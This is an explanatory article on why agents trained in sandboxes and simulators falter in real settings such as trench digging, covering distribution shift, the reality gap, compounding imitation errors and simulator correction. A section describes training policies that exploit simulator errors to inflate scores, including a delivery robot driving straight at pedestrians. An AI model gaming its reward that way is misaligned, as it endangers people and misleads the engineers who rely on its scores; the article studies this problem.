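# Why AI agents trained in structured environments struggle in unstructured real settings

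## What changes when an agent leaves its training environment?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task. Software-repair programs, household robots and driverless excavators can all be agents. Engineers usually train agents in structured environments, such as video games, physics simulators and isolated copies of software projects. These have fixed rules, limited variation, clear feedback and an easy way to start again. Unstructured settings, such as homes, open ground and building sites, are not arranged for the agent and vary in ways nobody has listed in advance. An agent that performs well in training often performs worse in these settings.

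Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into actions. A reward is a numerical score for how well the agent did. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end. A reset returns the environment to a starting state for the next attempt.

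### Fixing code and digging a trench

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup for an agent that fixes bugs. The agent starts with a snapshot of a software project and a written description of the fault. It issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each, and ends the episode by submitting its edits. A program then runs a list of required tests, including some that failed before the repair and others that already passed. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because an automatic check computes it.

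An agent controlling an excavator that digs a trench on a building site receives camera images, laser scans of the ground and the positions of the machine's joints, and it sends commands to the boom, stick, bucket and swing. In *From Target Selection to Digging*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built such a system on a scaled-down hydraulic machine that digs from a pile of soil. They used simulation to train the policy that carries the bucket to and from the pile, rewarding progress along a planned path and penalizing straying from it, tilting the bucket wrongly or moving abruptly. Episodes can end in more ways than they can for the coding agent. In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), an episode ends on success, a safety violation or a timeout.

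The most visible difference between the two jobs is how much conditions vary. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of test problems for code-fixing agents, holds 500 problems from 12 projects, all in the programming language Python. The bugs differ, but the commands and the rule for passing stay the same. No fixed set of problems covers the conditions a digging machine can meet. The boulder study varied six soil properties in its simulator, including cohesion, friction between soil and tool, and weight per unit of volume, but a real site also has rubble, roots, rain and other people's vehicles. Zhao and colleagues ran all their physical experiments in one type of soil, with the machine standing still.

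The coding agent can also see nearly everything that matters to it. In the sandbox that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it reads program output, error messages, file listings and test logs, and the sandbox has no connection to the outside. The agent can learn what a file contains by opening it. An excavator's laser scanner measures only the surface of the ground, and records of what lies below are often no help. Construction Equipment Guide's *CGA Applauds NULCA Paper on “System Designed to Fail”* (2026) reports on a paper in which American utility locators complain of pipes and cables that are missing from the maps or poorly placed on them. The excavator can find such a pipe by digging, but it may hit the pipe in the process.

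Feedback on code arrives within seconds. When coding agents were trained in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), with 128 copies of the environment running in parallel, a single command took about 0.2 seconds to run and the final reward took 10 to 16 seconds to compute. The excavator gets some of its feedback just as fast, since its sensors report the bucket's position many times a second. Measuring the result of the work takes longer. To score a scoop, Zhao and colleagues weighed the soil in a truck standing on a scale, then had to empty the truck and re-zero the scale before the next measurement. It may take days to find out whether a trench wall will hold. Slow feedback matters because learning takes so many attempts. The boulder-digging policy needed about eight years of simulated experience, which a single real machine would have to work just as long, without a break, to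 gather.

The contrast in accuracy is weaker than it looks. Automatic tests are quick and repeatable, but they pass some bad work and fail some good work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Those agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the finding concerns the tests more than the limits of the agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark's problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, though the share across the whole benchmark may differ. OpenAI explains elsewhere that programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular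 change, not to define every acceptable one. For the excavator, a number that is easy to measure may be precise but still be the wrong measure of the work. A scale can weigh a bucketful of soil to within a fraction of a kilogram, but a contractor pays for a trench of the right depth, in the right place, with nothing broken.

The last property is how hard it is to undo a mistake. Agents that can type any command sooner or later try dangerous ones, as *What Broke & Why* warns, but in a sandbox the damage stays in a copy that engineers throw away. Yuan and colleagues needed about 24 seconds to prepare a fresh copy with their own method and 90 with the standard one. When a machine digs real soil, each scoop changes the pile for the next, and shovelling the soil back does not restore its original state. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats the lack of an exact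 and inexpensive reset as a basic difference between physical and digital work. Some mistakes also have consequences that a repair cannot undo, such as the evacuation of a street when a gas main is damaged. The Common Ground Alliance, an American association that works to prevent damage to buried utilities, estimates the yearly cost of such damage at $83.2 billion, according to Water Online's *New Report* (2026). Repairs make up only 5.9% of that sum, and the rest comes from outages, delays, injuries and other consequences. These figures come from a statistical model that assumes a high rate of reporting, so the total is uncertain.

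Whether an agent can practise depends on two properties, reversibility and measurability. Reversibility is how reliably and easily someone can restore the state that existed before an action. Measurability is how soon, easily and accurately someone can score the action's result.

### Where a shift can enter

Researchers describe both agents with the same mathematical object, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, build it from seven parts:

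$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in. A state of the building site includes the shape of the ground, everything buried in it and the position of the machine. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state. It depends only on the present state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward. The agent receives an observation from the set $\mathcal{Z}$ rather than seeing the state itself, and $\mathcal{O}$ describes how a state produces an observation. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

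Observations don't reveal the full state, so the agent keeps a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states, and updates it from its past actions and observations. The policy $\pi$ maps the belief to an action. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) locate this difference by breaking one step of interaction into its parts and asking which part has changed. Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $z$ an observation, $a$ an action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Four of their inequalities cover most of what can go wrong on a building site, and the examples are illustrative.

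| What differs | In symbols | For the coding agent | For the excavator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situations it meets | $p_{\text{train}}(s_0) \neq p_{\text{use}}(s_0)$ | A far larger project than any in training | A sloping site crowded with parked vehicles |
| What the sensors show | $p_{\text{train}}(z \mid s) \neq p_{\text{use}}(z \mid s)$ | A log that cuts off long error messages | Dust on the laser scanner |
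| How the world responds | $p_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s,a) \neq p_{\text{use}}(s' \mid s,a)$ | A new library version that changes what a command does | Wet clay that grips the bucket |
| What counts as success | $p_{\text{train}}(r \mid s,a,s') \neq p_{\text{use}}(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Maintainers who also want readable code | A contractor who wants a sound trench, where training rewarded soil moved |

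Wibowo and colleagues also count the machinery that carries out the policy as a source of change. For example, engineers may compress a neural network to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may choose different actions.

A shift requires a change in the rules that govern the environment, not just in how it looks. The pile looks different after every scoop, but if the simulated soil collapsed by the same rule, the agent has practised for this. A shift can also be invisible at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts 70% of its episodes on the left and the rest on the right, and its camera is accurate. Later it starts only 30% of them on the left, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still appears to start on the left 70% of the time, so the images don't reveal the change until it moves.

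*Physical AI* lists the symptoms that each shift tends to cause in robots. Overshooting, slipping and jamming point to a wrong model of how the world responds. A correct plan carried out in the wrong place points to a sensing problem. Failures that cluster on unfamiliar objects or layouts mean that training did not cover them, and attempts that would pass in simulation but fail in reality mean that the success test was wrong. Each problem needs its own remedy, since better friction estimates do not help an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal. Resistance to one shift also does not imply resistance to another. In the experiments that Wibowo and colleagues ran and reviewed, no learning method performed best under every kind of change.

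### The reality gap and the performance gap

Practice on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often turn to simulators, which, as Liu, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, points out, can run faster than real time and reset automatically. The simulated world is then one POMDP, $\mathcal{M}_s$, and the real world another, $\mathcal{M}_r$. The difference between them is the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues give formulas for its two main parts, the dynamics gap and the perception gap:

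$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The dynamics gap is the average (written $\mathbb{E}$) difference between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what does happen, taken over states and actions that occur in reality. The perception gap is the same comparison for sensor readings. Errors about situations that never arise in reality don't affect either gap.

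The performance gap concerns a particular policy. Let $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average in environment $\mathcal{M}$ over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R\big(s_t,\pi(b_t)\big)\Big], \qquad G_{\text{perf}} = \big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|.$$

A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap. If real soil resists the bucket twice as strongly as simulated soil, a policy that pulls for three seconds and then lifts will reach full depth in the simulator but not on the site. A policy that keeps pulling until it measures full depth will still reach it on the site, though it will take longer. The simulator is equally wrong about the soil in both cases. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a simulator cannot copy reality exactly and does not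 need to, as long as the policy is robust to the remaining differences.

How much an error matters also depends on how strict the task is. When Zhao and colleagues compared the same motion policy in simulation and on their machine, the bucket had to finish within 25 centimetres of its target. In a separate test of fine motion, the limit was 2 centimetres, so an error of 10 centimetres would fail that test but not the first.

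Digging simulators can also compensate for inaccuracy by varying their soil settings. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) compared a simulated excavator with a real one under the same commands. Varying the mass of the simulated soil particles produced a range of bucket paths that included the real ones, so no single setting had to match the real soil. The comparison was made by eye and does not establish that the simulated forces were right.

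Sun and colleagues let a coding agent practise without running any code. Instead, a language model predicted what each program would print and whether the tests would pass. The agent's base model had solved 6.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 52.0% after learning from recorded examples and 55.0% after further trial and error. It was able to learn from predicted feedback, though most of the gain came from the examples.

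The formulas can miss failures. A policy that does nothing earns the same reward in simulation and in reality, so its performance gap is zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the real-world score is high. An agent can also fail when the dynamics and perception gaps are both zero, because neither covers the choice of starting situations or the definition of success. *Physical AI* describes a simulated test that passes a part once it is pushed in to the right depth, even though it would work loose in a real fixture. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards may also depend on information no real sensor supplies, such as the exact moment of a collision. Simulated resets may put objects in positions and at speeds that nobody could arrange by hand.

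### Two explanations for failure

One explanation for why agents fail outside training is that real settings differ from the training environment. A policy that worked in training may face different objects, sensor readings, physics or criteria for success. Such differences are likely because real settings vary widely and have hidden states. If they are the main cause of failure, a better simulator or more varied training data should fix most of the problem, and an agent should work in a new place without having practised there.

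The other explanation is that the real world gives agents little opportunity to learn. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, says that to practise, an AI system needs an environment that it can reset, that allows many attempts and that can reward the result. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, equates the ability to check solutions with the ability to build an environment for reinforcement learning. A software sandbox meets these conditions fairly well, but a trench on a building site hardly meets them at all. On this view, an agent trained on the site from its first day, with no reality gap, would still learn very little, because it could make few attempts, could not undo them and would seldom find out how they had gone.

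The explanations are compatible but hard to separate in practice. Engineers train excavators in simulators because the machines can get so little practice on real ground, and the simulator then introduces a reality gap. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by studying cases where only one of the obstacles is present, either robots with ample varied data but no chance to practise in the new place, or machines that practise exactly where they will work, with people to reset the scene and score the results.

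## Why do small differences turn into failures?

A nearly accurate simulator can still produce a policy that fails. As *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) points out, a policy that solves a task perfectly in simulation may never solve it on a real robot. This is partly because simulators leave things out. Training can also steer a policy towards the simulator's errors. In addition, one small mistake can put an agent in a situation it has never practised, where it makes more mistakes.

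### What simulators leave out

Simulators simplify physics because an exact calculation would take too long. Aljalbout and colleagues list the simplifications and the symptoms they tend to cause. Contact is one of the hardest things to model. When a robot picks up a mug, the fingertips flatten slightly, friction changes with the speed of sliding, and the mug may stick and slip in quick succession. Simulators usually replace this with a few contact points and a simple friction rule. A policy trained on that rule may learn a grip that holds the mug in simulation but lets it slip in reality.

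Errors in simulated contact can also make a successful attempt count as a failure. In an example from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a robot places a can correctly in a basket. Within a single physics step, the simulator then calculates that the can is inside the basket wall, and the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. Such ejections were frequent in tests of more than ten robot-control models, so simulated scores understate how good some policies are.

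Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid. Towels, cables and sacks of sand change shape when a gripper closes on them, and a real robot's arm bends and vibrates under load. A policy trained only on rigid objects can behave unpredictably when part of the towel it is lifting stays on the table.

Machines also change with use. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with the temperature and age of the cells. A legged robot that clears a gap on a full charge might fall short an hour later because its motors can no longer deliver the torque the policy commands. Over a longer time, wear loosens the gears and makes the joints less stiff, so performance drifts and the robot may start to vibrate.

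Simulated sensors often have random errors of a fixed size. The errors of a real depth camera vary with distance and surface, and the camera tends to lose data at the edges of objects. The camera's errors also persist from one image to the next, so averaging several images does not remove them. A real robot may therefore keep reaching for the wrong spot, even if its policy copes well with simulated noise.

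Simulated motors typically respond instantly, but real ones lag behind their commands, and hidden filters in the manufacturer's software may alter those commands before they reach the motor. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, in which the joints trailed their commands by 80 milliseconds, or four control steps. A policy trained without any lag would detect no movement, increase its command and then overshoot. The usual symptom is jerky or unstable motion, especially at high speed.

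Communication is nearly perfect in simulation, but real links delay and lose messages. Many robots slow to a safe stop when an interruption is long, and simulators almost never include this behavior. The robot may freeze or jerk, and the policy must then continue from a half-finished movement that never occurred in training.

Rewards and resets that exist only in simulation cause trouble even if the simulated physics is accurate. If every training episode starts with a block already balanced on the robot's fingertips, the policy never practises picking one up, and it may perform far worse in reality than in simulation. A control method that uses the reward while it runs also fails if no real sensor can supply that reward.

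### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

Training favours simulator errors that inflate scores, because it searches through a huge number of possible behaviours for the one with the highest simulated score. A behaviour can score highly either because it is good or because an error in the simulator raises its score. Suppose an ordinary scoop of soil earns 10 points both in simulation and in reality. Another movement earns nothing in reality but 12 points in simulation, because the simulated soil sticks to the outside of the bucket. Training will favour the second movement. A more thorough search is more likely to find such an error.

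A policy can exploit a simulator even when the simulated physics is accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it can take advantage of wrong assumptions about people. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, for example, a delivery robot can save time by driving straight at them.

Engineers may overlook these errors when they check a simulator against records of normal operation. The dynamics gap covers only what occurs in reality, and nobody scoops soil with the outside of a bucket. The gap can therefore be small even when the simulator is badly wrong about the behaviour that training will select.

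Singh tested a simulator with this kind of blind spot. Some recent simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict a robot's next state, then run forward on their own predictions. Singh rebuilt one of these, the Robotic World Model, using the 200 seconds of walking recordings that its developers had released. The robot never falls in those recordings, yet during training, part of the network has to decide whether the imagined robot has fallen. Singh trained policies inside the simulators and tested them in a separate, conventional physics simulator. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still, although the developers' own simulator produced policies that walked. The experiments covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, and none used real hardware.

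### How one mistake leads to others

The theory of accumulating errors comes mainly from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the expert performs the task many times and the policy learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. When the policy then acts on its own, a slightly wrong action takes it to a state the expert never visited, so the recordings don't show what to do there.

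Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step $t$, in the states that the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until the first disagreement, the policy follows the expert's path and pays nothing extra. The probability that the first disagreement happens at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on, the policy may do as badly as possible for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. If $J(\pi)$ is now the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

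$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;\epsilon T^2.$$

One factor of $T$ appears because a longer task gives more chances to make a mistake, and the other because each mistake can spoil more steps.

Take a task of 50 steps and a policy that errs once in a thousand decisions, so $T=50$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. If one mistake ruins the step on which it occurs and every later one, the expected number of bad steps is

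$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\big(1-0.999^{t}\big)\approx 1.3.$$

The bound is 2.5, about twice as much, because it is calculated as if every mistake came at the start. The average also hides how uneven the results are. About 95% of attempts contain no mistake, and the other 5% lose roughly half their steps.

Now suppose the agent recovers from each mistake and loses only two steps. The expected number of bad steps is about $50\times 0.001\times 2=0.1$. The policy makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but they lead to less than a tenth as many bad steps. The difference widens as tasks get longer. With 100 steps, the expected number of bad steps rises to 4.9 without recovery and 0.2 with it.

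The agent has to learn how to recover from mistakes, but an expert who never makes them cannot demonstrate this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The resulting policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. A new policy learns from these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

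The benefit depends on a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see why, imagine that the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the two disagree on that step, and then by at most $u$. Going from an attempt controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the learner takes $T$ such changes, so

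$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;u\,\epsilon\,T.$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, which may be harder than the expert's. DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after enough rounds. If the expert can always recover in a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the excess cost grows in proportion to $\epsilon T$. If a wrong action cannot be undone, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $\epsilon T^2$. DAgger can therefore teach an agent to recover from mistakes only where the task allows recovery.

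Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. With behaviour cloning, training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and did not show how to correct a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the policy had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. Both games made practice easy; for instance, when the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track.

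### Newer theories of accumulating error

The $\epsilon T^2$ bound is correct, but it can make long tasks look harder to learn than they are. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They considered the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, instead of counting errors step by step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, this chance shrinks with more demonstrations and does not depend on the episode's length. A departure can spoil at most $T$ steps, so for a given number of demonstrations, the bound on how much worse the policy can do than the expert grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

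This result assumes that the policies the learner can choose from include the expert's and that the same rule governs every step. Under these conditions, no method that consults the expert during training can offer a better general guarantee. Foster and colleagues still expect such methods to help in practice. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they adjusted scores for episode length and found that longer episodes did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

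Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are usually continuous quantities, such as forces and angles. A learned steering angle will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so counting how often the two differ makes little sense. It is more useful to measure whether a small deviation shrinks or grows. An error of one millimetre that grows by 10% at every step reaches almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps.

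Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections keep it steady but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert risks applying the wrong corrections. In a simulated system designed to be difficult, sending no commands led to smaller final errors than any of the learned policies did.

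These results describe the worst case. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and that more complex policies can avoid it in their difficult example. One such policy uses action chunking, where the robot commits to a short sequence of movements before it looks again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

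Accumulating error does not explain every failure of imitation. Action chunking is usually thought to work by limiting this error, because it gives the policy fewer decisions to make. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on a simulated robot that screws a leg onto a table. Accumulating error did matter with only 100 demonstrations, but with 200 to 1,000, the policy's limited memory mattered more. Human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while the policy saw only the two latest images. If a person had paused before picking up the leg, the policy could not tell how long it had been pausing, so it would line up with the leg again and again without ever grasping it.

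Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions but not this endless repetition, because the corrections also relied on memory that the policy lacked. Giving the policy a longer history worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best long-history policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts while reacting quickly to new images, whereas the best short-history policy reached 90.6% and needed longer chunks. The direct test of accumulating error covered only this task, but a robot that repeats itself may need a longer memory more than practice at recovering.

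### How far off can a simulator's prediction be?

A similar calculation applies to errors in the simulator. A result called the simulation lemma bounds the performance gap of any policy by the error in the simulated dynamics and rewards. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits its first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, that the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and that in every state it gives at most a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states. In this notation, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it becomes

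$$G_{\text{perf}}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the task. With $\gamma=0.99$, this length is 100 steps, and the highest possible total reward is also 100. The effect of errors in the dynamics grows with the square of this length, as does the effect of mistakes in behaviour cloning.

The lemma soon stops being informative. If the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step and its rewards are exact, the bound is $0.99\times 0.01/0.01^2=99$. A policy that scores 100 in simulation could then score anything from 1 upwards in reality. At 5%, the bound is 495, which is impossible when the largest total is 100. Lobel and Parr found the reason. The standard proof adds a new error at every step, even after the simulated and real outcomes have nothing left in common. They corrected this and obtained the smallest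 bound that these assumptions allow:

$$G_{\text{perf}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for $\gamma=0.99$ and exact rewards.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The gap reaches the improved bound in a simple case. A machine earns 1 point per step. In simulation it works forever, but on real ground it has a 1% chance at each step of sinking into mud permanently. It scores 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality. If it could free itself after two lost steps, its real score would be about 98. The gap would shrink from about 50 points to 2, even though the simulator would be wrong about the mud just as often. As in imitation learning, the harm from an error depends largely on whether the agent can recover.

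Even the improved bound is often far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the simulator's error is as large as allowed in every state and always in the most harmful direction. Real errors may partly cancel out, or occur in states that the policy never visits. The measure of error can also exaggerate small differences. If a simulator predicts that a bucket will stop at exactly 1.000 metres and it stops at 1.001, the prediction counts as entirely wrong, although the difference hardly matters for digging. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better mathematics will not improve such bounds much, and that engineers should instead change what simulators learn to predict well.

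The survey describes a second version of the lemma, closer to how learned simulators work. It adds two terms, the simulator's error on its training data and the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected those data. A simulator that is accurate on its training data can therefore make wrong predictions for a policy that behaves very differently from the one that collected them. That difference in behavior is also the condition for exploitation.

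Singh's results show that a simulator's short-term accuracy can be a poor guide to its long-term accuracy and to whether it produces useful policies. Singh compared two ways of training a learned simulator. One had it predict a single step from a true state. The other had it continue from its own predictions, which resembles DAgger in that the network practises on states produced by its own errors. The first method gave better predictions one step ahead, but after 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the second was better in all ten test episodes. Singh also adjusted 18 copies of the developers' simulator with new data. All 18 then predicted the test physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed, whereas the original produced policies that walked.

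### Equal in training, different in use

Two policies can train in the same simulator and earn the same score, yet perform very differently in the same real setting. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples from the training setting. Nothing in the process favors one of these models over another, so which one it produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers that set a network's starting values.

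A standard epidemic model illustrates this. Early infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal this rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. Both versions fit the early data equally well, and more data from that period would hardly help to tell them apart.

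Neural networks that perform almost equally well on familiar data can perform differently on unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test images, their accuracy was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Similarly, two models that detect eye disease were almost equally reliable on photographs from four familiar types of camera but differed noticeably on a fifth type that was absent from training.

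A change in the images explains why average accuracy fell, but not why identically trained copies performed so differently. If the change were the only cause, all the copies should fail in much the same way, and testing one would reveal the weakness of the rest. With underspecification, a successful test is evidence only about the copy tested.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes a similar problem with walking robots. Khor and Weng trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In one run, the reward peaked after about 3,000 rounds of training, dipped, and then stayed within a narrow range up to round 20,000. Any policy saved during that plateau looks about as good as the others, but according to the paper, the simulated reward does not reliably show which one will walk best on the real robot, and engineers usually find out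 by trying several. Underspecification may not be the only cause, since the reward may also omit part of what makes a good walk. For example, two policies could earn the same reward on a flat simulated floor even though one barely lifts its feet and would trip on the edge of a carpet.

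## How far can training in simulation carry over to reality?

Engineers can make a simulator more accurate, or they can train a policy that copes with the simulator's remaining errors. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the known methods into these two groups, and most successful projects combine several methods. Researchers call the whole process sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training on the real robot.

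A small example helps to compare the methods. A robot has to push a block so that it slides 0.5 metres across a table and stops. The push is quick, so once the block is moving, only friction slows it down. If the block starts at speed $v$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, it travels

$$x=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},\qquad g=9.81\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

In the simulator, the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is 0.5, and the policy learns to slide the block 0.5 metres by giving it a starting speed of $\sqrt{2\times 0.5\times 9.81\times 0.5}\approx 2.21$ m/s. On the real table $\mu$ is 0.4, so the same push sends the block 0.625 metres. A fixed policy repeats this push and overshoots by 12.5 centimetres every time.

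### Making the simulator more accurate

System identification adjusts the simulator to match measurements of the real system. Engineers send a series of commands to the robot and record how it moves. They replay the same commands in simulation and calculate how far the two motions differ. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the offline replay error:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

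The engineers adjust the simulator's friction, masses and delays until this error is as small as possible, and then retrain the policy. For the block, one recorded push is enough, because a starting speed of 2.21 m/s and a distance of 0.625 metres imply a friction coefficient of 0.4. In the corrected simulator, the policy learns to start the block at 1.98 m/s, which is the right speed for the real table.

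This works if the simulator has the right equations and only the numbers in them are wrong. The lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* calls wrong numbers parametric mismatches. Non-parametric mismatches are effects the simulator leaves out, such as the complicated flow of air around a drone. Suppose the real table has a friction of 0.4 for the first half-metre and is covered beyond that by a rough cloth with a friction of 0.8. The 2.21 m/s push now stops after 0.56 metres. A simulator with one friction value for the whole table can reproduce this only if that value is 0.44, and the push calculated from that value overshoots by about 3 centimetres.

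Recordings can also fit more than one explanation. If the robot knows how hard it struck the block but not how fast the block left, it cannot tell a light block on a rough table from a heavier one on a smooth table. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a block 12% heavier than expected stops where a block of the expected weight would stop with a coefficient of 0.5. Engineers therefore look for test movements that help them tell the unknowns apart, and one method in the lecture chooses the movements whose recordings should provide the most information about them.

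A learned residual model handles effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Engineers keep the simulator and train a second model, usually a neural network, to predict its errors from real recordings. The corrected simulator adds the two:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}(s_t,a_t)+r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator's prediction and $r_\phi$ is the learned correction. With the cloth on the table, the robot would push the block at several speeds, and the model would learn the error in the simulated distance at each speed. Some projects instead train a model to correct the actions, by finding which real command produces the movement the simulator predicted.

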